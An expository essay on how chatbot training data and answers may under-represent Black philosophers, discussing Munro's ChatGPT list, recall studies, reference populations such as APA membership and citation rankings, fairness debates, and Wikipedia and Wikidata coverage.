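# Under-represented people in chatbot training data and answers, with Black philosophers as the example

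## What chatbots learn from and how people go missing

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it. That text covers some people at length and others barely at all, and chatbot answers can repeat or widen the imbalance. A representation gap is the difference between a group's share of a source or an answer and its share of a reference population, the set of people used for comparison. Black philosophers are a useful example because university courses neglected many of them long before chatbots existed. But nobody appears to have published a systematic audit of how chatbots treat them, and most of the measurements concern physicists and other scholars.

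The best-known example is a screenshot that Daniel Munro posted on Twitter on 3 March 2023. It shows ChatGPT's response to the request "Name 10 philosophers": Plato, Aristotle, Immanuel Kant, Friedrich Nietzsche, Jean-Jacques Rousseau, David Hume, René Descartes, Thomas Hobbes, John Stuart Mill and Søren Kierkegaard. All ten are European men. Mayo's *ChatGPT & Me* reproduces the post and records that it had 2.4 million views.

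This is one answer from an old model. The same chatbot might have given a different list a minute later, and whether ten names can show bias depends on whom you compare them with. We can't tell from later reports whether the list has changed. Steinbauer (2026), in *News*, says reporters at The Times asked several chatbots a different question, who their favourite thinker was, and got one answer from each: ChatGPT chose Hannah Arendt, Grok chose Nietzsche, and Gemini declined to pick but pointed to Socrates.

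People often attribute lists like Munro's to the training text. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, warns that biased data can lead models to reproduce Western-centred canons. That may well be right, but the training text accounts for only some of the places where a name can drop out.

### From a philosopher's work to a chatbot's answer

Anton Wilhelm Amo, whom kidnappers took as a child from what is now Ghana to Europe, taught philosophy at German universities in the eighteenth century. Before a chatbot can name Amo, someone has to write about him and put the writing online. A program has to copy the page, a filter has to keep it, and a model has to learn something from it. Further training then affects whether the model mentions him, and a web search may add him while the chatbot is answering.

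People first go missing in print. According to Bass Connections' *Project Vox*, which describes a Duke University project on neglected philosophers, the 1,150-page Norton Introduction to Philosophy has one page of writing by a woman between Plato and the 1950s. For Black philosophers the evidence is more anecdotal. ka’Nobuhlaluse (2026), in *Reflections on Mapping an A–Z Philosophy BlackList*, describes building a list of 158 Black thinkers with two undergraduates, Jayden Dawson and Raven Waugh. Waugh found material on Malcolm X and Angela Davis fairly easily, but had to work much harder for thinkers from the Global South such as Khondlo Mtshali. Dawson was astonished at how much material there was on the names, much of which Dawson's courses had left out. Both accounts can be true because a philosopher can publish a good deal and still get little discussion from others, and discussion multiplies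 the mentions a model can learn from.

The writing also has to be on the open web. A monograph that exists only in print or behind a publisher's paywall may never enter a model's training data. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) survey research on how models lose rarely documented information. They note that models do worse on historical facts that get little attention in current writing, and that this most affects communities whose records were digitized late or unevenly.

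Next, a program called a crawler follows links from page to page and saves copies. It can miss pages that few others link to, and sites that block it. Developers then apply quality filters, rules or classifiers used to choose which pages to keep. A filter meant to remove spam can also remove a small journal's badly formatted archive, or a page in a variety of English that the filter's designers did not have in mind. The remaining pages, along with books and any other text the developers add, form the training corpus, the text from which a model first learns, mostly by predicting the next piece of text.

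Outsiders can rarely check what a commercial corpus contains. Since January 2026, a California law has required developers to describe the sources and types of content in their training data (AGORA, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*). The law firm Goodwin (2026) calls OpenAI's document a short summary that touches on each of the law's twelve categories of information. Mondaq, a legal-news site, reports that Anthropic and Google also complied, in varying detail, while xAI sued to challenge the law. A description by category doesn't list individual pages, so nobody could use one to find out whether a particular article on Amo was included.

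Developers often call the first round of training "unsupervised", meaning that nobody labels the text. The model receives the start of a passage, say "Anton Wilhelm Amo taught philosophy at the University of", and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The passage supplies the answer, "Halle", so the training software can measure how far off the prediction was and adjust the model's internal numbers to make "Halle" more likely. It repeats this word by word through the corpus. Nobody marks Amo as a philosopher or as Black, and no step compares the number of passages about Amo with the number about Kant. *Fragile Foundations* (2025), a report from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, describes the data behind such models as "uncurated". That is a bit strong, since developers filter the data, but it seems right about balance, because a page's quality score takes no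 account of whom the page is about.

According to Badhe and colleagues, the expected adjustment a fact produces in the model is proportional to how often the fact appears in the corpus. If a corpus held ten thousand passages on Kant for every one on Amo (an invented ratio), the model would get ten thousand corrections about Kant for each one about Amo, and later corrections on other subjects could partly undo the one about Amo.

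At this point, a model continues text but does not yet reliably answer questions. Post-training then turns it into a chatbot and shapes how it answers. In OpenAI's early method, which Mayo reproduces as a flow chart, people first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. People then ranked several outputs from best to worst, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the chatbot answered new prompts, and training adjusted it towards answers that the second model scored highly.

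Amo can lose out in that process even if nobody involved has an opinion about him. If raters prefer lists of names they recognise, lists of famous names will score higher. Badhe and colleagues argue that the data behind such scoring favours common topics, and that a chatbot can hedge on obscure questions or give generic answers. They draw on work about other subjects, so applying their argument to lists of philosophers is a guess.

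Many chatbots can now also look up documents while they compose an answer, often through a web search, which ChatGPT did not have when Munro typed the request. This is called retrieval, and it can help a chatbot include a person about whom the model learned almost nothing. But the search has to find the right page, and Badhe and colleagues warn that retrieval systems may also favour well-covered subjects. A search for famous philosophers mostly returns pages about philosophers who are already famous. Chatbot answers also end up on the web, where crawlers collect them for the next corpus, and the survey predicts that this loop will erode rare facts further.

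### Unknown, unmentioned or misdescribed

A model can fail to represent Amo in three ways. It may have no information about him. It may describe him well on request but never name him when the question leaves the choice of person open. Or it may name him but describe him incorrectly. These failures need different tests. Recognition is a model's ability to describe a person correctly when given the name. An unprompted mention is when the model names a person the user did not name. Munro's request tested only unprompted mention, so it doesn't show what ChatGPT could have said about Amo or W. E. B. Du Bois if asked about them by name.

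In early 2023, Ms. Magazine's *ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the chatbot could not discuss Bessie Smith's influence on American music, and attributed this to the training text. That may be right, but the failure alone doesn't establish it, because a chatbot can fail in the same way when it has learned the information but can't retrieve it.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether a model had stored a fact and whether it could recall it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage, cut off just before the key name or date, and had it either finish the sentence or answer a question about what came next. They counted a fact as stored if the model succeeded in more than half its attempts at either task. They then removed the passage and asked four plain questions about the same fact,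 two in each direction (where did Oasis play their first show, and which band played its first show there?). A model "knew" the fact only if it got each of the four right more than half the time.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet they failed to recall 26–34% directly, and still failed on 11–12% when they could generate reasoning before answering. Recall was worse for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored almost as many of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages (94.5%) as from the most-visited fifth (99.5%), but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages, against 84.6% from the most-visited. GPT-5 also did worse when it had to identify the subject from a fact (74%) than when the question supplied the subject (82.9%), and a request for philosophers is closer to the first task.

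So a frontier model that never mentions Amo may well have stored a fair amount about him. But Calderon and colleagues tested only facts with a Wikipedia page behind them and questions with a single right answer, and the newest models they tested were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. A model could still have stored little or nothing about a philosopher who has no Wikipedia page.

An open list adds another difficulty because it has limited places and the same people tend to take them. In *One world, one opinion?* (2024), Alan Turing appeared in 96% of the answers about computer scientists and Leonardo da Vinci in 93% of those about artists, though the models tested are now old. This tendency to favour people who are already prominent is called popularity bias. It can exclude a lesser-known white philosopher as easily as a lesser-known Black one, but it produces a racial gap when prominence differs by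 race.

The closest evidence on Black thinkers comes from *Insidious by Design* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026), in which two South African academics put four questions about development to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot between September 2025 and February 2026. When asked how the "developed" world differs from the "underdeveloped" world, none of the chatbots mentioned Frantz Fanon, Samir Amin or Achille Mbembe, all major critics of the usual account of development. One of the sixteen answers to the four questions mentioned Dambisa Moyo, who wrote a well-known attack on aid. McKenna and Tshuma say that models can write about African thinkers on request, so the omission doesn't seem to come from a lack of information. This evidence is only suggestive, because the questions did not ask for thinkers and the article doesn't count the Western thinkers in the same answers, which may have been left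 out too.

Misdescription often begins in the sources. While working on ka’Nobuhlaluse's list, Dawson noticed that people tend to tell Amo's story as a European rescue, as if his education had made him valuable, and to pass over the violence of his kidnapping. A model that learned from such accounts could name Amo in every list and still repeat the distortion. Duke Today's *Lost and Found* (2025) reports that the fact boxes in Google results, which often draw on Wikipedia, are wrong or incomplete for many women philosophers. Project Vox's *Increasing Visibility and Accuracy* claims that the quality of Wikipedia entries directly affects what ChatGPT tells students about someone like Émilie du Châtelet. That is plausible given how models learn, but it is a causal claim and needs a test. Missing information can also lead to misdescription, because models asked about obscure people often generate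 a fluent, false biography where "I don't know" would have been correct.

Stereotyping is a separate problem that concerns how a model portrays a group, not which members of the group it mentions. In December 2022 Steven Piantadosi got ChatGPT to write a small program that judged from race and gender whether someone would make a good scientist, and the program approved only white men. McKenna and Tshuma found subtler stereotyping when they had chatbots continue stories about named characters. The chatbots tended to place characters with Black African names in a township and give them a hardship to overcome, while an Afrikaner named Schalk got an engineering course and a timetable. A chatbot that writes such stories could still give a well-balanced list of philosophers, and one that writes fair stories could still never mention Amo.

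### What a claim of under-representation has to state

The claim that ChatGPT leaves out Black philosophers can be checked only after someone specifies the group, the reference population, the stage and the measure.

Who counts as a Black philosopher depends on how both words are defined. ka’Nobuhlaluse follows the South African writers Steve Biko and N. C. Manganyi in treating Blackness as a political identity rather than a fixed biological one. Waugh used the same definition but struggled at first to see some racially ambiguous thinkers as Black, and attributed this to American habits of classifying people by race. The list also includes the singer Miriam Makeba, so "philosopher" needs a definition too.

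Whether a chatbot's recommendations look biased can depend on the population they are compared with. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) examined who wrote the papers that three chatbots, including ChatGPT-4 and GLM, recommended. Most were men, as were most authors in the real data. The study's chi-square tests, which check whether two sets of proportions differ by more than chance would explain, found no significant difference by gender, race or country, though the proportions could still differ by an amount the tests couldn't detect. Compared with the world's population, the same recommendations would look heavily skewed towards men.

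The stage matters because a model can have a philosopher in its training data and recognize the name in a test, yet never mention that philosopher unprompted. Evidence about one stage therefore does not carry over to another. The measure matters too, because Black philosophers' share of all the names given is a different figure from the share of answers that include at least one Black philosopher. A complete claim, with invented numbers, might read: in 1,000 answers from one named model to the request "Name 10 philosophers", 2% of the names belonged to people on the BlackList, who make up 6% of the philosophers with entries in a particular encyclopedia.

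## Choosing the population to compare with

Researchers could compare the philosophers a chatbot names with the academic profession, the authors whom other philosophers cite most, the historical canon, everyone who has ever done philosophy, or humanity as a whole. Black people make up about half a percent of the most cited recent authors and roughly 15% of humanity. A chatbot that named one Black philosopher in every hundred would therefore over-represent them relative to the most cited authors but greatly under-represent them relative to humanity.

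### The academic profession

Using the profession as the comparison population assumes that a philosopher is someone with a degree or a job in philosophy. Researchers can count such people, at least roughly. In *What Is the State of Blacks in Philosophy?*, Botts, Bright and colleagues (2014) counted Black philosophers in the United States name by name. They included anyone who had a philosophy PhD from an American programme, was studying for one, or had an academic job in such a programme. They started from an existing list by Bill Lawson, removed people who had died or retired, and added names from the Society of Young Black Philosophers, a University of Michigan list and an email list. Then they searched the websites of universities where Black philosophers clustered. Finally, they went through every American doctoral programme, looking for names to match the head counts published by the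 American Philosophical Association (APA), the main professional body.

They defined a Black person as someone who identifies as Black, but they did not ask everyone on the list. In some cases they guessed how a person would identify, using photographs and other clues on websites.

By May 2013, Botts and colleagues had found 156 Black philosophers, 141 of whom were still working or studying in a philosophy programme. Those 141 made up 1.32% of the combined total of 7,269 non-retired academic members of the APA and 3,420 doctoral students in American programmes. The share was 0.88% among doctoral students and 4.3% among tenured professors. Botts and colleagues describe the share as low at every career stage without much change, but the second figure is almost five times the first. Part of the difference may come from the denominator. They divided by the 1,774 tenured professors who belonged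 to the APA, but their list could include Black professors who were not members, so 4.3% is probably too high.

Botts and colleagues also estimated their own errors. In a second count in December 2013, they found 14 people they could have found the first time, which suggests that they had missed about 8%. The total of 156 is much less reliable. National data showed an average of 5.3 Black philosophy doctorates a year, or about 233 people over 44 years. Adding the 30 current students gives 263, so the list had missed around 40%, which Botts and colleagues take as a rough measure of how many leave the profession. Their count of people still in philosophy is close to the figure in *Being a Black Woman Philosopher* (Gines 2011), which put the number of Black philosophers in the country at fewer than 125.

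The newest figure is higher. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Philosophy Should Be Among the Most Diverse Disciplines, Not the Least*, reports that 4% of regular APA members in 2025 described themselves as Black, against 14% of the American population. In the population that Botts and colleagues used, 4% would be about 430 people, three times as many as they found. Some of the difference may be real growth since 2013, but nobody can tell how much from these two figures, because Botts and colleagues searched for names while the APA figure relies on members' own reports.

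Doctorates provide a separate check. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate* lists 438 philosophy doctorates from American universities in 2024. The table gives race only for the 308 recipients who were citizens or permanent residents, and 11 of those were Black, or 3.6%. Across all fields the share was 8.1%. Three more Black graduates would have raised philosophy's share by about a percentage point. A Nigerian who came to the United States on a temporary visa to study philosophy isn't counted as Black in the table.

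It is unclear whether the Black share is rising. Eleven doctorates is twice the old annual average, but Schwitzgebel thinks the situation isn't changing at all. *The Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Diversity of Philosophy Students and Faculty* found that every commonly measured minority group except Native Americans had increased substantially among philosophy majors since 2000. The combined minority share of doctorates rose from 7.6% in 2000 to 18.7% in 2022, according to Daily Nous' *More Minorities Are Earning Degrees in Philosophy*, but most of that rise could have come from other groups.

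All these figures are for recent philosophers in the United States. Everyone on Munro's list was a European who died before the APA existed, so the American profession is a strange comparison.

### The most cited authors and the canon

A comparison with the most cited authors assumes that an answer should reflect influence and that citations measure it. *The 376 Most-Cited Contemporary Authors in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) uses the bibliographies of that encyclopedia, a free online reference work written by specialists. Each author born in 1900 or later got one point for every main entry that cited them, however many of their works it cited. Schwitzgebel thinks this tracks influence in mainstream English-language philosophy better than Google Scholar does.

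Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Women Constitute 12% and People of Color 3%*, then coded the 376 authors by gender and ethnicity, using personal knowledge, web pages, names and photographs. He found 44 women, and 11 people who were Hispanic or not White. The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright made an independent count in a half-joking blog post, *Callipers Kofi* (2024), and got nine rather than 11. The counts differ only over two Latino philosophers, which Bright attributes to differences in how British and American people classify ethnicity. Two people on the list (0.5%) are Black: Kwame Anthony Appiah (158th) and Charles Mills (joint 335th).

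The share is even lower in a ranking of individual works. In *The Gender and Race/Ethnicity of Authors of the Most-Cited Works*, Schwitzgebel (2025) reports that, as far as he knows, none of the 253 works cited most in the encyclopedia's entries is by a Black author.

*What to do about gender and geo/linguistic bias in academic citations?* (Robeyns, 2019) quotes a colleague's guess that an earlier version of the encyclopedia ranking favours the teachers of the people who write the entries. Bright adds that the editors' choice of topics is far from random, and that the encyclopedia understates how much attention work by people of colour gets in everyday research. But Bright thinks it does reflect what people believe a newcomer needs to read. That is fairly close to what a user might want from a short list.

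But Schwitzgebel's ranking starts with authors born in 1900, so it excludes all ten people on Munro's list. The natural comparison for them is the historical canon, the past philosophers whom courses and anthologies treat as essential. People don't agree on exactly who belongs to the canon, so they have no agreed figure for its Black share. An auditor could count the names in a set of textbooks, but the result would depend on the textbooks chosen. Bright suspects that the Chinese philosopher Mengzi and the medieval Islamic philosopher Ibn Sina would rank well if the encyclopedia count had no date limit, so even a strict measure of influence might give a less European list than ChatGPT's.

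Comparing a chatbot's answers with the canon is also circular. If courses left out Amo for bad reasons, a chatbot that copies the courses will match the canon perfectly and leave him out too.

### Everyone who has done philosophy, and humanity

One way around that problem is to count everyone who has done philosophy, whether or not a university employed them or anybody cited them. Nobody has a total, but people can build lists of those whom other lists miss.

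Zinhle ka'Nobuhlaluse, who teaches at Southwestern University in Texas, started the A–Z Philosophy BlackList in February 2025 by listing Black thinkers who had shaped ka'Nobuhlaluse's work. ka'Nobuhlaluse chose to include peers and early-career scholars. The paid student assistants, Dawson and Waugh, researched the biographies. One inspiration was the autobiography of the South African activist Ellen Kuzwayo, which ends with lists of the country's first Black women doctors and lawyers. ka'Nobuhlaluse says the roster is not exhaustive and reflects the position of the people who made it, and plans to expand it into an encyclopedia.

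Botts and colleagues limited their count to American programmes and tried to find everyone in them, which is why they could calculate a percentage. The BlackList, which has no such limit, can help an auditor notice that a chatbot never mentions Julius Nyerere, but it can't be used to calculate a share unless someone compiles a list of non-Black thinkers by the same rules.

According to ka'Nobuhlaluse, lists of influential Black philosophers too often stop at the global North. Entry rules are part of the reason. The rule that Botts and colleagues used excludes anyone who trained and worked entirely in Africa. That is sensible for a study of the American profession, but reusing their names as a list of "Black philosophers" would leave out most African philosophers. Requiring a university post would exclude Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, whose political philosophy, Ujamaa, shaped the country's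 schools and economy. Requiring a doctorate would exclude many women in particular. South Africa, for example, celebrated its first Black African woman with a philosophy PhD only in 2018.

The other part is that compilers begin with people they have heard of. Dawson noticed that whether a thinker was familiar almost always depended on whether white institutions had acknowledged them. Searching in English excludes more people. In a 2018 study, Schwitzgebel and three collaborators found that 97% of citations in leading English-language journals were to work originally written in English.

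The last candidate is the world's population. Using it assumes that interest and ability in philosophy are spread evenly, and that prominence would be too if people had equal access to schooling and publishing. Sub-Saharan Africa has roughly 15% of the world's people, so 15% is a reasonable estimate of the Black share today. That figure is less obviously right for a list that goes back to Plato, when populations were different and modern racial categories did not exist.

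### What ten names can show

Suppose a chatbot chose ten names at random, drawing each independently from the reference population. If Black philosophers made up 1.3% of that population, the chance that the list would include none of them would be 0.987^10, or about 0.88. If they made up 15%, the chance would be 0.85^10, or about 0.20. At 1.3%, it would take 229 draws to have a 95% chance of including at least one Black philosopher, because 229 is the smallest n for which 0.987^n is no more than 0.05.

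| Reference population | Black share | Chance that ten draws include no Black philosopher | Draws for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cited authors (Schwitzgebel's list) | 0.5% (2 of 376) | 0.95 | 562 |
| U.S. philosophy programmes in 2013 (Botts and colleagues) | 1.3% | 0.88 | 229 |
| Regular APA members in 2025 (Schwitzgebel) | 4% | 0.66 | 74 |
| Humanity | about 15% | 0.20 | 19 |

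A random draw of ten American philosophers would usually include no Black philosophers, and even a random draw of ten people from all of humanity would include no Black people one time in five. Munro's screenshot is therefore weak evidence of bias on any of these comparisons.

A user who asks for ten philosophers doesn't want a random draw from American philosophy departments, which would mostly produce people they had never heard of. But popularity bias can turn a small share into a complete absence. In Schwitzgebel's ranking, the highest-placed person of colour is Jaegwon Kim, at 59th, and the first Black author is Appiah, at 158th. A chatbot that recited the ranking from the top would always leave Black philosophers out of its first 157 names, whereas 157 different people picked at random from the same list would include no Black philosophers only about a third of the time.

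The names in a list also depend on each other. A model that has just written "Plato" is more likely to write "Aristotle", and one that begins with the Greeks may carry on through European history in order. If an auditor asks a hundred times and gets the same ten names each time, the auditor has a thousand names but knows little more about the range of people the model would mention than after the first answer. Two hundred and twenty-nine names would be enough only if each name were drawn independently of the others.

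If a model names the same ten Europeans a hundred times, its preference is very stable, and the omission of Black philosophers isn't bad luck. But the lottery calculation can't show whether the preference is unfair, because a perfectly accurate ranking by influence could produce the same list.

### What a fair answer would reflect

The case for using influence as the standard is that someone who types "Name 10 philosophers" plausibly wants the people they will meet in a first course. Kant has had far more influence on philosophy than Amo, whatever the reasons, and a list that didn't reflect this would mislead the reader. Each name added for balance also replaces one that the reader may need more.

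Bright makes a related argument about academic citations. If authors cited scholars of colour to correct an imbalance, readers would discount those citations, and the scholars would get less prestige from them. Citations would also become a worse guide to what an author found important. Bright, who is Black and co-authored the 2014 count, calls the idea awful and says it would hurt him directly.

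The same could happen to chatbot lists if users came to believe that some names were there for show. But the analogy with citations is imperfect, because a citation is a scholar's testimony about what mattered to a piece of work. Nobody gives such testimony when a chatbot produces a list, and most users don't know how the list was produced. If people treat the list as a record of influence, it can also increase the influence of the people on it, because students look up their names.

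Few people would want a list that includes Plato to mirror today's profession. Today's profession is a better comparison when a user asks who is working on free will now. The right comparison also depends on the subject. Of the Black philosophers whom Botts and colleagues found, 44% worked on Africana philosophy, which concerns the thought of Africa and its diaspora, and 42% worked on race. Black philosophers probably make up far more than 1.3% of specialists in those subjects, so an all-white answer to a question about the philosophy of race would be much harder to excuse than Munro's list.

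Schwitzgebel would object to treating the profession as a neutral standard. He argues that questions about justice, knowledge and death matter to everyone, so one race has no innocent reason to care about them more than another. If anything, people who suffer under existing institutions have more reason to think hard about those institutions. General barriers to academic careers can't fully explain the profession's make-up, because philosophy is less diverse than most fields, as the doctorate figures of 3.6% and 8.1% illustrate. He concludes that this make-up is a sign of injustice, and that in a just society historically excluded groups would be over-represented in philosophy. If he is right, even the population share would be too low a target.

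Readers disputed this in the comments on *Philosophy, Especially, Should Welcome Demographic Diversity*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Aeon Skoble, who had served on seven hiring searches in twenty years, recalled perhaps two Black applicants and saw no evidence that the academy was closed to them. Others replied that the applicant pool leaves out people who gave up earlier because they lacked money or encouragement. A commenter using the name Caligula's Goat asked whether anyone has a duty to make a discipline match the population, and said that American census categories are a rather arbitrary way to divide people. Amod Sandhya Lele thought that a philosopher in a non-English-speaking country would bring a department a more different perspective than an American with a different skin colour would. Lele's objection matters for chatbots because a list of philosophers could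 meet any racial target with professors from American universities and still include nobody who worked in Africa.

Supporters of a corrected record think that an answer should make up for past neglect instead of passing it on. They argue that omission harms people. ka'Nobuhlaluse studied philosophy in Johannesburg without one Black thinker on the reading lists. Dawson first read Black philosophers at university and finds it heartbreaking that other Black students have to wait for a privilege that many never get. After looking for the thinkers on the BlackList, Waugh was no longer surprised that people act as if Black philosophers don't exist. Supporters also argue that omission harms knowledge, and Schwitzgebel says that philosophy advances through the clash of different views and that uniformity dulls it.

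These accounts are believable, but they concern years of courses and don't measure how a list of ten names affects someone who reads it. One answer presumably has a tiny effect, and the worry is about millions of similar answers reaching people who never take a philosophy course. Nobody knows how much influence Amo would have had in a fairer world, so a developer trying to correct the record would have to use some rule instead, such as matching the world's population or including at least one African thinker.

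The defence that a list reflects influence is strongest when the user asks for the most influential philosophers. It is much weaker for "Name 10 philosophers", which doesn't mention influence, and weaker still for "Who should I read on justice?", where Mills's criticism of social contract theory may be more useful to the reader than another famous name. A chatbot can also say which criterion it used. Munro's list could accurately be headed "Ten philosophers who are central to European university courses", so that readers know there are others.

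### Whether "bias" is the right word

Some scholars doubt that it makes sense to call a general-purpose chatbot biased. Bias is a departure from a standard, and anti-discrimination law supplies one when a program decides who gets a loan. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, argue that there is no such standard for the general use of language models, so people who call a model biased aren't saying what it is biased relative to. They cite a review of 189 papers on bias in AI, 82% of which gave no working definition of bias.

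They propose asking instead what position a model's answers come from, a question borrowed from feminist theories of knowledge. They say the training corpus, later tuning, the developer's standing instructions and the conversation each add a layer to that position. ChatGPT's ten Europeans would then be more a view of philosophy from one position, perhaps that of a traditional Western introductory course, than a faulty measurement of the field.

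This describes the list well and is a useful warning against treating any answer as neutral, but it gives a developer little idea of how much to change. The lack of a standard is also less of a problem for names than for poems or conversations, because a researcher can state a reference population and count. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that bias can be measured in limited situations, and a list of ten names seems to be one. Stating a population also means taking a position, though.

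*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) is more hopeful about models. Neuman suggests that they might approach a "view from everywhere", an idea that Murray-Rust and colleagues reject, since models learn from many people's writing without being any one of those people. But Neuman also holds that calling a model biased assumes a moral baseline, and asks whether developers who want to correct a model should weight voices by population, vulnerability, expertise, past exclusion or equal representation. Neuman sees no neutral answer, and calls reweighting a model "itself an act of political philosophy."

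Neuman's point about moral judgments also applies to names. If a chatbot's lists of ten philosophers matched the world's population, they would average one and a half Black philosophers each. If they matched the APA's members, two lists in five would include one, assuming that no list had two. If they matched the most cited authors, about one list in nineteen would. A developer can't determine which of these to aim for from facts about philosophy.

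Leaving the weights alone is also a choice. Neuman notes that literate, affluent and well-connected people produce and preserve more documents than others, so an uncorrected model gives their interests extra weight without anyone having defended it. Some weightings are still better than others. A developer can explain why a weighting rule suits the user's question, and critics can dispute the explanation and check whether the answers follow the rule.

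## Counting who is documented in Wikipedia and other reference works

After choosing a reference population, an auditor can look for gaps in encyclopedias before testing a chatbot. Wikipedia is the obvious place to start because anyone can search it and chatbots are trained on it. *The representation of female economists on Wikipedia* (Venus, 2024) cites an estimate that Wikipedia text makes up 3–5% of the training data of many language models. Volunteers write Wikipedia, so a philosopher gets an article only if someone wants to write one and other volunteers don't delete it.

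### How a scholar gets an article

Wikipedia's contributors choose their own topics, so a philosopher gets an article only if someone takes an interest and drafts one. Anyone can write a draft, but publishing it directly requires a registered account, normally at least four days old and with at least ten edits. Most contributors are men. Venus puts women at 15% of contributors in 2021, and in 2024 they were about 14% of active editors worldwide. Figures on editors' race are much scarcer. Adams, Brückner and Naslund (2019), in *Who Counts as a Notable Sociologist on Wikipedia?*, say that most contributors are white men, but they cite a source from 2011. White men can write about Black philosophers, and Adams and colleagues stress that a gap among editors doesn't logically have to produce a gap in the articles.

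The volunteer then needs sources. Wikipedia bans original research, so an editor who has read all of a philosopher's books and found them brilliant can't say so unless a reliable publication independent of the philosopher has already said it. If no newspaper profiled the philosopher and no journal reviewed the books, the volunteer has nothing to cite, and the earlier neglect carries over into Wikipedia. Waugh had trouble finding material on Khondlo Mtshali for the BlackList, and a Wikipedia editor would have the same trouble. In 2001 Jimmy Wales, who co-founded the encyclopedia, advised editors to write about "what people believe" rather than "what is so". Editors who follow that advice perfectly will repeat whatever earlier writers believed about who mattered.

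An article can also attract new sources. Venus estimated that having an article brought a researcher about two more news mentions a year. The estimate relies on a translation tool that made new articles more likely and reached Wikipedia's language editions at different times. Editors can later cite some of the new mentions, which makes it easier to write about people who already have articles.

To have a Wikipedia article, a philosopher must be "notable". The general guideline asks for significant coverage in reliable, independent sources. A separate guideline for academics lists eight criteria, and meeting any one of them is enough (XOR'easter and Bayer, 2023, *Gender, race and notability in deletion discussions*). A scholar can qualify by holding a named chair or by having a large impact on the field, which editors often judge from citations. These criteria help scholars whom the press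 ignores, but they reflect other kinds of neglect. Adams and colleagues point out that women and scholars of colour hold fewer named chairs at research universities, and that the usual citation databases undercount books. A philosopher who taught in Accra and published with a local press could fail every criterion for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the work.

Finally, any registered user can nominate the article for deletion. *Survival of the Notable* (Huq and Ciampaglia, 2024) describes the process. Anyone can join the discussion, which lasts about a week, and then an administrator, an editor with extra powers, reviews it and carries out the result. The administrator may keep the article, delete it, merge it into another one, or replace it with a redirect, which sends readers to a different page. Clear-cut cases such as vandalism don't need a discussion.

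Wikipedia's editors sometimes misjudge who should have an article, or at least change their minds. They turned down a draft on the physicist Donna Strickland, who still had no article when she won a Nobel Prize in 2018, though both of her co-winners had had one since 2005. They deleted the article on Clarice Phelps, a Black nuclear scientist who helped discover a chemical element, three times and restored it three times. In 2017 they deleted one on Tonya Foster, a Black feminist scholar, which somebody recreated in July 2020 without objection. Foster took up a named chair that year, so both decisions may have followed the rules, but an audit in 2019 would still have counted Foster as missing.

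### Counts by gender, nationality and ethnicity

WikiProject Women in Red, a group of Wikipedia editors who write about women, counted 430,722 biographies of women among the English edition's 2,119,863 on 14 March 2026, or 20.32%. The share was about 15% when the group started in 2015. It is lower for people born in earlier centuries. Huq and Ciampaglia cite an estimate that women are the subjects of 5–10% of biographies of people born in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, the period of Amo and Kant.

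There is no equivalent figure for race. The nearest substitute comes from Wikidata, a companion database to Wikipedia that stores facts about people, such as occupation and citizenship, in separate fields and covers many people who have no Wikipedia article. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) compares the records of 6,505,428 people, downloaded on 6 August 2026, with the world's population. It divides each group's share of the records by its share of the population, so a ratio of 1 means proportional coverage. The ratio was 5.50 for Western European and North American nationalities, 0.27 for nationalities of the Global South, and 0.11 for women from outside Western Europe and North America.

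These figures are rough at best. Kronk also reports that Western countries had about 53% of the citizenship statements and 14% of the world's population, which gives a ratio of 3.8, not 5.50, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The figure for non-Western women also looks too low. If non-Western people had the other 47% of the statements, and 29% of them were women, the same share as among everyone in Wikidata with a stated gender, the ratio would be about 0.3. Most people in Wikidata (62%) have no citizenship statement, and including them in the total would lower the ratio to about 0.12. That may explain the reported figure, but this is a guess. Westerners are heavily over-represented in all of these calculations.

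Nationality is also a poor stand-in for race, since a Black British philosopher counts as Western. It would be more direct to count philosophers whose "ethnic group" field in Wikidata contains a value such as African American, Yoruba or Afro-German, but only 78,065 people, or 1.20%, have anything in that field. When it is blank, there is no way to tell from it whether a philosopher is Black or white.

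Scaling up from the 1.20% won't work either. Of the people with a stated ethnic group, 22.4% are African American, which is not a plausible estimate for the whole database. Editors presumably fill in the field when they think someone's ethnicity is worth remarking on, so they record some groups more often than others. Kronk's statistical tests are consistent with this. The skew is extreme for sexual orientation, where 75.5% of the people with a stated orientation are not heterosexual, because editors rarely record that someone is heterosexual. An auditor who wants to know about Black philosophers therefore has to look up names from a list compiled elsewhere.

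### Comparing scholars with similar careers

If few Black scholars have Wikipedia articles, the site's editors may have overlooked them, or universities and publishers may have overlooked them first, leaving editors with few sources. To tell how much each contributes, researchers take a list of scholars from outside Wikipedia, check who has an article, and compare Black scholars with others who have had similar careers.

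The best evidence on race comes from Adams and colleagues' study of American sociologists. They listed 2,978 faculty members in the sociology departments of 96 research universities in 2014. They coded race from photographs, names and CVs, so the categories record perceived rather than self-reported identity. By 2016, 14% of the white sociologists had a Wikipedia article, compared with 7% of the others. The white sociologists were also more senior and more cited on average, so the researchers controlled for rank, year of PhD, whether the department was in the top 20, and the h-index, a measure on which a scholar with ten publications cited at least ten times each scores 10.

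After these controls, the odds of having an article were 28% lower for non-white sociologists than for white ones, and 25% lower for women than for men. If a white sociologist had a 14% chance of having an article, a non-white sociologist with a similar career would have had about a 10.5% chance. Adams and colleagues conclude that career differences explain only about half of the raw gaps.

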